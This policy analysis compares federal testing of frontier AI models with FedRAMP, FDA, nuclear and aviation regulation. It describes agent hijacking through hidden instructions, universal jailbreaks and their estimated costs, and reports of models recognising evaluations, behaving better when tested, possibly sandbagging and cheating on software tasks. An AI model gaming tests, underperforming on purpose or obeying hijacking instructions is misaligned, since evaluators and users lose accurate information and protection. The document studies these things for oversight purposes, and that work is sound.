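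FedRAMP also shows how central approval can delay product improvements. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that reviews of significant changes often took four to 12 months. Providers often sold agencies separate government versions, which FedRAMP itself called less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones. FedRAMP has since begun letting providers notify agencies of many changes instead of waiting for permission. Frontier developers would need something similar for routine updates, since they could replace a model several times during a four-month review.

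Relying on one central body also risks delay. FedRAMP once offered a route through a Joint Authorization Board, but the board stopped work before its replacement was ready, leaving providers that had spent time and money on that route waiting. Representative Nancy Mace said in September 2024 that the administration had "created a bottleneck" by closing the route. If developers came to depend on a single CAISI approval, a lapse in the centre's funding or a change of leadership could delay all of them.

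FedRAMP has since moved towards relying on existing outside security assessments as well as its own. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed using them so that agencies could quickly try cloud services for low-risk work. A bank could treat a federal AI test similarly, running a small trial based on the result and doing its own review before giving the model access to customers' accounts. The sale would start sooner, and the bank would keep its own check.

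A frontier developer that sells a cloud service to agencies may need FedRAMP approval as well as a CAISI test, and GSA (2025) has given AI services priority in the FedRAMP queue. Neither review can replace the other, because FedRAMP examines whether the service protects an agency's data, while CAISI examines what the model could help an attacker do.

FedRAMP also has advantages that a federal AI test lacks. Its users are all agencies of one government, a statute requires them to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, and they can read the security file before relying on it. California, Britain and a private bank do not have to presume that CAISI's tests are adequate. They also cannot see what a federal test covers, because the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

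## Whether central testing spreads good practice

Levy also predicted that centralised testing would speed the development of best practice. If that is right, a federal test could be worth having even if it saved no time. When government testers find a fault and the developer fixes it, as in the cases supporters often cite, only that company's product becomes safer. For good practice to spread to other developers, someone usually has to publish the method or pass it on.

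### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. In July of that year, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two new security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in something the agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

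CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so this work did not hold up the launch.

AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its usage rules and how it trained its classifiers. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger, and its testers needed sophisticated methods to get past all of them. The testers also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

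Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Government testers found several ways around early versions. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards to resist a whole class of attacks.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. NIST (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Still, a company has little reason to invent a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. It is harder to know what would have happened without government testing. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours and might have found some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic mostly credits CAISI and AISI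 jointly, so CAISI's own share is unclear.

The 2026 evidence for CAISI is thinner. Amazon, not CAISI, reported the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's new classifier. CAISI checked the safeguards before and after the change, which is useful but different from finding the fault.

Both companies also found that testers did better with deep access over a long period. Anthropic showed testers its classifiers' scores as they worked, and OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. OpenAI concluded that continuing work with testers can yield more than a single evaluation before release. A 30-day review of a nearly finished model is much closer to a single evaluation than to continuing work.

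### Methods that testers published

NIST published draft guidance on managing the risk of misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The drafts cover how a developer can anticipate misuse, measure the risk, protect a model from theft and decide whether to release it. In January 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on running automated benchmarks and reporting their results.

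Developers have read this guidance, and some helped to shape it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its list of *Publications* includes comments on the misuse guidance, a proposed NIST testing standard and CAISI's questions about AI agent security. The forum published its early best practices for safety evaluations on 31 July 2024, the same month as NIST's first draft, so it would be hard to show that a practice found in both documents began with the government.

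In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor also reported on hijacking attacks against an agent built on an Anthropic model. The strongest existing attack in a public benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks written for that model succeeded 81%. A developer that had run only that benchmark would have badly underestimated the danger. The testers published their improvements to the benchmark so that others could use them.

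Britain has gone further in providing testing software. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. An evaluator writes the tasks and scoring rules, and Inspect gives the tasks to a model, runs any tools the model calls and records the results. Two testers using the same Inspect evaluation can compare their results more easily than if each had written their own software.

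### What other developers have adopted

System cards and safety policies are the obvious places to look for adoption. In one clear case of a government tester's work reaching another developer, xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 gives results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that AISI staff helped to write. But most mentions of government testers in system cards, including OpenAI's, report what the testers found in the developer's own model. These mentions are evidence that the developer gave access, but don't establish that it learned a method from tests on a competitor. Outside the developers, two independent research groups, METR and Epoch AI, have adopted Inspect.

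One of the most widely adopted practices, the frontier safety policy, came from METR rather than a government tester. These policies set out how a developer will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, a developer piloted the first policy that September, and twelve developers now have one. Governments helped by gathering companies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where many promised to publish such policies. Publishing a policy is an undemanding test of practice, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve of these policies commit each company to do.

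The most direct measure of whether good practice has spread is how well different developers' safeguards hold against the same attacks. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, made this comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

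| Model | Developer's first testing agreement with the US centre | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2024 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2024 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | May 2026 | $58 for every area tested; $24 for hacking alone |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which had worked with the American centre for nearly two years, did far better than the two developers that had signed less than three months before FAR.AI published. This fits the 2025 accounts of government testers strengthening safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI also invested heavily in their own safeguards. Google, one of the two recent signers, had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 models, so government testing was not entirely new to it.

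The gap is evidence against the idea that good practice spreads by itself. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers had publicly described the defences and were already using them. Ignorance therefore explains little of the gap. A developer might leave the defences out because they cost money, slow the product down or block harmless requests, and in that case even excellent advice from CAISI might not change its decision.

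Broader ratings are also uneven. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh despite its new agreement with CAISI, while Meta, which was not among CAISI's five partners, rose from sixth to fourth. Two months is too short to judge the agreement's effect, but developers' safety practice evidently depends on much besides federal testing.

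Developers also have ways to share lessons without CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the forum alerted researchers at other member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. By February 2026 the forum had set up procedures for sharing jailbreaks and other flaws, according to its *Progress Update*. Only members can take part. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024 but xAI did not, so CAISI could be most useful by passing warnings to developers outside the forum.

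Government expertise shared with one developer can also reach its competitors through the forum. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the forum as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the agency. No other developer is known to have used the blueprint to build a classifier.

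### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic called for after the Fable 5 dispute appeared in draft in early July. Anthropic proposed five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An evaluator first scores the attacker's gain over existing tools. If there is no gain, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the evaluator adds the scores for the draft's other criteria, such as breadth and ease of use, and the total sets a minimum level. Evaluators can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

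Under these rules the Amazon jailbreak would probably have started at CJS-0, because every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. Officials might still have raised the level if they thought the technique would work on harder flaws. They would then have had to explain that judgement, which they did not do in their June letter.

The comparison with existing tools could let the weakest developer lower everyone's standard. If attackers can easily get the same help from a competitor's badly protected model, evaluators might give a low score to a jailbreak of a well-protected one. That score would still be a fair measure of the extra danger.

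On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a fuller rating system, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that the security industry uses for ordinary software flaws. Like Anthropic's draft, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This is good evidence that an idea spread from one developer to an industry body in about four months. The system is not yet a common standard, because neither CAISI nor the White House is known to have agreed to use it, and it can't prevent another Fable 5 dispute if officials judge jailbreaks in some other way.

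CAISI did not lead this work, though Anthropic said the government gave feedback. Developers may soon rely on CAISI even less for standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

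### What secret tests can teach

A developer that can't see the classified benchmark may learn only whether its model passed the threshold. If it did, the developer knows the model is dangerous but not which skill made it so. The developer also learns nothing about its safeguards, because the executive order's benchmark measures hacking ability. Officials may share more, and staff with security clearances could discuss the weaknesses in detail. The developer might then improve its own model a great deal without its competitors learning anything.

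CAISI's public reports used to give outsiders much more information. In late 2024 its predecessor and AISI published long accounts of their tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Another developer could try the same technique on its own model and compare the results.

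The June 2026 order to stop publishing removed this route. Cybersecurity Dive noted that NIST had even removed its press release about the May agreements. CAISI can still brief its five partners, but smaller developers, customers and academic researchers don't get those briefings. Nobody outside can check the centre's methods.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the methods and every result of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test questions private. In November the tracker reported that attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 49 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. Customers and competitors can use this comparison without seeing the questions.

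### Crash-test ratings

American car safety regulation offers a way to spread good practice without delaying products. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and don't need government approval before selling a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars, tests some for compliance and can order a recall. Under a separate programme begun in the late 1970s, it crashes cars at higher speeds than the basic standard required and publishes the results. Buyers have been able to compare cars by star ratings since the 1990s.

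Manufacturers learned to do well on the tests, and by the late 2000s so many cars were earning four or five stars that the agency made them harder, starting with 2011 models. The ratings gave manufacturers a reason to exceed the legal minimum and let everyone see which designs worked, though they were not the only reason cars became safer.

CAISI could do something similar with released models, and private groups have already started. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of the group's own. The index measures whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Including harmless requests is important because a rating based only on refusals would reward developers for making their models less useful.

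Ratings would probably influence AI developers less than they influenced carmakers. People buy a safer car partly to protect themselves, whereas a jailbreak usually harms someone other than the customer. A customer may even prefer weaker safeguards because they block fewer legitimate requests. Safeguards are therefore more like car features that protect pedestrians, which American crash ratings left out for decades. Governments could create demand for stronger safeguards by buying only models that meet a minimum standard, as FAR.AI suggests.

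Attackers can also use poor ratings to choose which model to try. Testers can reduce this danger by giving the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing the results, and by withholding details of the attack. But while a car can cause little damage before the agency tests it, a model with exceptional hacking ability might cause great harm in its first week. Ratings after release are therefore best suited to ordinary models and routine updates.

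### Products that pass the test and fail on the road

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company designing a product to deceive an official test. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test from signs like the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

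These cars had passed official checks before going on sale, and would have kept passing if regulators had only repeated the standard laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The agency then added less predictable driving conditions to its own tests.

A test can also narrow a manufacturer's attention without any fraud. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private group funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, but when the institute later tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, only one did well enough to earn a good rating. Some manufacturers had evidently improved the tested side more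 than the other.

AI adds a difficulty, because a model may recognise a test even if no engineer meant it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have since become much more capable, so they are probably better at recognising tests.

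A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer forbidden covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. A model could therefore behave more reliably for an evaluator than for customers. It might also hide its hacking ability by deliberately doing badly on a capability test. Safeguards that run outside the model are less affected, because a separate classifier blocks a dangerous request whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

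Models can also cheat to get a better score. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Evaluators who looked only at the final scores would have missed the cheating and overestimated Sol's skill. More realistic tasks, close reading of what the model did and checks after release help catch cheating, as road tests did with diesel cars.

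### One official test or several

If an official test decides when a developer can sell its model, the developer has a strong reason to prepare for that test before anything else. If the test covers hacking, for example, a developer short of time might move staff to it from work on biological safeguards or from studying whether the model obeys instructions.

The leading companies show little sign yet of relying on the federal test alone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its results in alignment tests that the federal benchmark doesn't cover, and it still publishes results from several outside testers. The risk is greater for a company with fewer staff and less interest in safety.

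The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol support keeping several testers. Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing before the launch, while FAR.AI found none in the same model a few weeks later. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, but FAR.AI also used an automated toolkit of known techniques and warned that an expert could find far more. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* still listed Sol among the models with universal jailbreaks. If FAR.AI's test had been the only official one, Sol would have looked much safer than it did to AISI.

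A central tester can limit the narrowing by changing its questions often, testing for several kinds of harm and giving evaluators some time to explore without a script. This freedom helped in the 2025 work with OpenAI, where CAISI's team first judged the flaws in ChatGPT Agent harmless and found the serious attack only after investigating further.

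## Political pressure on other safety regulators

Even a government tester with excellent methods needs some protection from people who dislike its findings. CAISI lost a director and stopped publishing within a few months in 2026, but its history is too short to show what would protect it. American regulators of drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft have had formal safeguards for decades, and politicians and companies have often challenged them. Some of this pressure has caused delay, as when politicians kept an emergency contraceptive behind the pharmacy counter for years, but politicians have also pushed for faster decisions on drugs, e-cigarettes and reactors.

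### Emergency contraception

Plan B is a pill taken soon after sex to prevent pregnancy. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999, and its maker later applied to sell it without a prescription. Under federal law, the FDA's decision depends on whether buyers can use the drug safely and effectively without a doctor. In December 2003 the agency's panel of outside experts voted 23 to 4 to allow non-prescription sales to all ages, and agreed unanimously that the pill was safe to sell this way.

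The FDA didn't follow the panel. In 2006 it allowed sales without a prescription only to women of 18 and over. Edward Korman, a federal judge, concluded in 2009 that the agency had bowed to pressure from George W. Bush's White House, a finding he repeated in *Tummino v. Hamburg*. He told the agency to decide again, trusting it to assess the evidence fairly because the president and the FDA's leaders had changed. The agency took almost three years to reach a new decision.

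Under President Barack Obama, FDA scientists concluded that Plan B One-Step, a one-pill emergency contraceptive, should be available to all ages without a prescription, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. On 7 December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the agency to refuse the change, the first time a cabinet member had publicly overruled an FDA decision.

Both officials publicly explained their positions the same day. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step*, Hamburg (2011) set out the agency's finding and reported the secretary's order to refuse. In a statement reprinted by SCVNews (2011), Sebelius argued that the studies did not support sales to all girls aged 16 and under. Sebelius added in a memo to the commissioner that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11, and that the studies had not covered the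 youngest girls.

The judge went through the memo sentence by sentence. The FDA had told the company that it did not have to recruit a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13, so Sebelius had rejected the application for lacking data that the agency had waived. The judge also asked whether the studies were inadequate for everyone under 17 or only for the youngest girls. The government's lawyer replied that the commissioner couldn't answer, because Sebelius had made the decision.

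The judge could also compare the refusal with the agency's usual practice. Under a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, an agency may openly change a settled policy but may not depart from it irrationally in a single case. The FDA often relied on adult studies when it approved drugs for younger patients, and it used warning labels, not identity checks, to discourage children from using over-the-counter drugs.

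On 5 April 2013 the judge ordered the FDA to allow sales to all ages. Korman (2013) later described the override as "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The FDA announced on 20 June that it had approved Plan B One-Step (FDA, 2013).

The secretary's override had delayed wider sales by 561 days, and nine and a half years had passed since the panel's vote. The court corrected the decision, but a frontier AI developer would find it very hard to wait that long.

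### Hydroxychloroquine

In 2020 the White House wanted a drug made available sooner. The FDA normally requires good evidence from controlled trials before it approves a new use for a drug, but in a declared emergency it may authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This lower standard is useful in a pandemic, but it leaves officials with less evidence to cite when a president wants a product authorised quickly.

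On 19 March 2020 Trump praised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a possible treatment for covid. Nine days later the FDA authorised doctors to give doses from the national stockpile to hospital patients who could not join a trial. Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that develops medicines for emergencies, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had wanted much wider access and that career scientists had managed to limit it to hospitals. The health department replied that Bright had personally requested the authorisation.

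On 5 June the organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that the drug did not help. Of the hospital patients who received it, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those who received usual care, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA withdrew the drug's authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days.

Pressure from the president probably helped to speed up the FDA's authorisation of the drug, though officials would have hurried in any case. The legal standard, which required a reasonable belief that the drug might work, did little to prevent the poor decision but helped to reverse it once the FDA could no longer justify that belief. Much of the decisive evidence came from researchers whom American officials did not control. Britain's AISI could provide similarly independent evidence about a frontier model, but only if it gets access to the model. In September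 2026, the White House asked developers to delay that access.

### The priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new kind of voucher that speeds up the review of one particular drug. The *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with six months or more on the agency's other priority routes. A drug qualifies if it serves one of five national priorities, which include affordability and domestic manufacturing as well as unmet medical needs. The target excludes about 60 days of work before the company formally applies, according to the FDA's FAQ.

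Congress created the FDA's older priority vouchers and set the conditions for getting one. The safeguards for the new vouchers are in an FDA staff manual, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026). A council of senior officials hears from the review team and votes on a recommendation. The commissioner chairs the council but can't vote on whether to approve a drug. After the council votes, the head of the drug or biologics centre explains the centre's recommendation in writing. Staff must keep minutes and may ask for more time. An official must record the reasons for choosing each drug before issuing its voucher.

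These rules are sensible, but the agency had already chosen 15 drugs when it approved the first version in December 2025. The manual also does not require the agency to publish its reasons for choosing a drug.

The White House used the vouchers in its negotiations over drug prices. Associated Press (2026) reported that vouchers had repeatedly accompanied Trump's announcements of price cuts, and that FDA staff had rushed to vet two of them in time for a presidential news conference. CSPI's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a critical comment from a consumer group, reported that 10 of the 22 vouchers went to companies that had made price deals with the White House, and that the group could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22. In April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three.

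Some of this was open policy. If affordability is a stated priority, a price cut is a fair reason to review a drug sooner. But a price cut is not evidence that the drug is safe, so the more serious question is whether the pressure affected the reviews as well as the choice of drugs.

There is some evidence that it did. Staff normally spend up to 60 days checking that an application is complete. Eli Lilly wanted them to spend one week on the application for its obesity pill, and they agreed on two. One person involved told the Associated Press that when reviewers raised concerns about gaps in the application, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted it was legal, but the agency found a third who was willing to sign.

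Other cases suggest that FDA reviewers could still resist political pressure. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* reports that the agency took four months to reject a rare-disease drug that had a voucher, and based the rejection on information it already had when it awarded the voucher. When Reuters reported delays to several other drugs with vouchers, two regulatory experts found the news reassuring.

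A political appointee also slowed a drug in the FDA's priority voucher programme. FDA staff reportedly wanted to approve a wider use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, but the acting head of the agency's drug centre disagreed, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. Sanofi asked to leave the programme. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi, once on FDA course for speedy approval, gains late expansion* reports that the agency later approved the wider use outside the programme, after dropping plans for a meeting of external advisers.

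CSPI timed the first seven approvals from the announcement of the voucher.

| Product | Use | Days from voucher to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 3 |
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 54 |
| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | 80 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 112 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 189 |

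The average is 102 days, but this doesn't measure review time, because some companies may have applied long after getting their vouchers, and reviewers must have nearly finished with Bizengri before its maker got one. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) offers better evidence of speed, citing a Reuters report that several drugs were approved at least eight months sooner.

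It is too early to know whether faster reviews miss more safety problems. CSPI cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, which found that drugs on the FDA's older fast routes needed 38% more safety changes to their labels after approval. The speed of review may not be the cause, because riskier drugs may be more likely to take those routes. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the new timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

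A voucher can also delay other companies' products. Suppose a team has three drugs to review and each takes 30 days. If officials move the last drug to the front, it finishes on day 30 instead of day 90, but the other two each finish 30 days later. CSPI cites a report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on one voucher drug. CAISI has a much smaller staff, so favouring one developer could delay several others.

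The commissioner behind the vouchers, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) reports that Trump had pressed him to approve flavoured e-cigarettes, and also lists disputes over vaccines, abortion pills and rare-disease drugs. OPB's *FDA commissioner is set to resign after tumultuous tenure* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the departure who attributed it to "the fruit-flavored vape issue". An FDA commissioner has no fixed term, so a president who wants a product on sale can replace an official who hesitates.

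The agency has awarded no vouchers since. By November it had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, and career scientists were again overseeing the timetables for the nine still in the programme. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the programme, but the health department says it is continuing. The FDA still has no permanent head, because the White House withdrew its nominee in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

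Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under George W. Bush, had partly predicted this. He thought the law gave the commissioner wide discretion to reorganise reviews, but warned in January that a programme without rules behind it might not last: "If you live by the press release then you die by the press release." Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program* (2026) reported that some drugmakers had similar doubts and were hesitating to take part.

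### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had stronger formal protection than the FDA. It has five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A statute also gives the commission a standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

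On 23 May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to set firm deadlines, including at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one could keep running. He also told it to cut the expert panel to the minimum the law required. Three weeks later he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

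Hanson's fixed term therefore did not protect him. The Supreme Court had already let Trump remove members of two other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, so even a commissioner with a strong case could be out of office for a long time. That September, two of the remaining commissioners told senators that they too could lose their jobs. E&E News had reported in July that a representative of Trump's cost-cutting team told the commission to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested.

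Reviews have become faster. The commission's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the commissioners approved construction in March 2026. But the trend began before Trump's orders. Congress passed a law in 2024 to make licensing more efficient, and the commission approved a NuScale reactor design ahead of schedule in May 2025, too soon for the new deadlines to be the cause.

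A faster review can be as good, particularly if the old one included a lot of waiting. TerraPower also needs a separate licence before it can run the reactor, so the commission has another chance to catch mistakes. But commissioners who fear dismissal may approve a doubtful design to meet a deadline, and a safety problem might take years to appear.

The administration also created a way round the commission through another of the May 2025 orders, which expanded the Energy Department's role in authorising test reactors. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not with the public. Seven months later, officials briefed AI developers on a testing framework that was not public either.

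### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pressure can come from the regulated company instead of politicians. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees inspect designs on its behalf. These employees are supposed to apply the FAA's rules, even though the manufacturer pays them.

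Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It gave the 737 MAX software that could automatically push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which congressional investigators later published, 39% of the employees who did checks for the FAA said they faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

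Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required the agency to approve the employees chosen to do its checks, and introduced fines for supervisors who interfere with them.

| Model | First flight | FAA certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
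| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | None by the end of 2025 | More than seven years |

Stricter oversight explains only part of this difference. The grounding also delayed work on the MAX 7, and Boeing later had to redesign an engine anti-icing system. Still, Boeing lost far more time after the crashes than a more careful review of the software would have taken.

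CAISI's own staff do its testing, so it delegates less than the FAA did. But developers supply the models it tests, much of its computing power and some of its technical help. If a developer understates what a new model can do, as Boeing did with its software, CAISI may test the wrong thing.

### Which safeguards held, and which CAISI has

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it failed | What CAISI has in law |
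|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Emergency contraception: the judge could examine them | Vouchers: no stated reason for 13 of 22 | No duty to publish results or reasons |
| Outside experts | Emergency contraception: their votes became evidence in court | The FDA ignored those votes for years; Trump had the nuclear panel cut back | No panel that reviews its tests |
| Courts | Emergency contraception: a judge reversed the refusal | The case took years | Little for a court to review |
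| Fixed terms | In none of these cases | Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner | No fixed term for its director |
| A legal standard for decisions | Hydroxychloroquine: the FDA withdrew its authorisation when the evidence changed | The emergency standard was low enough to allow the mistake | No standard for a safe model |
| Independence from the company | Congress strengthened it after the crashes | Boeing put pressure on employees who did checks for the FAA | No rule specific to CAISI |

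Publication was the most useful safeguard, partly because others depended on it. The judge in the contraception case could quote the scientists' conclusion, the panel's votes and the secretary's reasons. If the FDA had kept its finding secret and refused the application, the company would have had a much weaker case. But publication didn't prevent the override, and an administration that can bear some embarrassment may still overrule its regulator.

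CAISI has little legal protection of its own because Congress has not established it by statute. The commerce secretary can rename it, change its work or replace its director. Its parent, NIST, has a legal basis and an outside advisory committee, but the committee reviews NIST's general programme, not individual AI tests. Trump's June 2026 order on AI testing adds no protection for CAISI's findings.

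General whistleblower laws protect federal employees who report wrongdoing, and officials can be prosecuted for disclosing a company's trade secrets. Anyone can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the White House has used that law's exemptions to withhold the whole testing framework.

A developer would also find it hard to challenge a test in court. If a test is voluntary and doesn't forbid a release, a judge has no obvious decision to overturn. An export-control order does forbid something, but the main export-control statute exempts such orders from the law that let a judge review the FDA's refusal. Anthropic might have argued that the Fable 5 order violated the Constitution, but it probably couldn't have asked a judge to strike the order down just for being unreasonable.

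## Proposed designs for federal testing

In 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed ways to give government testing the legal protection it lacks, but none of their bills had become law by early December. The first proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

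In July, after seven weeks of collecting comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

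In November Trahan proposed a revision with assigned evaluators, a Senate-confirmed head and more room for state laws. On 19 November, three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The table omits it because it is not yet a bill.

| Question | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate talks (September) | Federation of American Scientists (October) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Trahan's revision (November) |
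|---|---|---|---|---|---|
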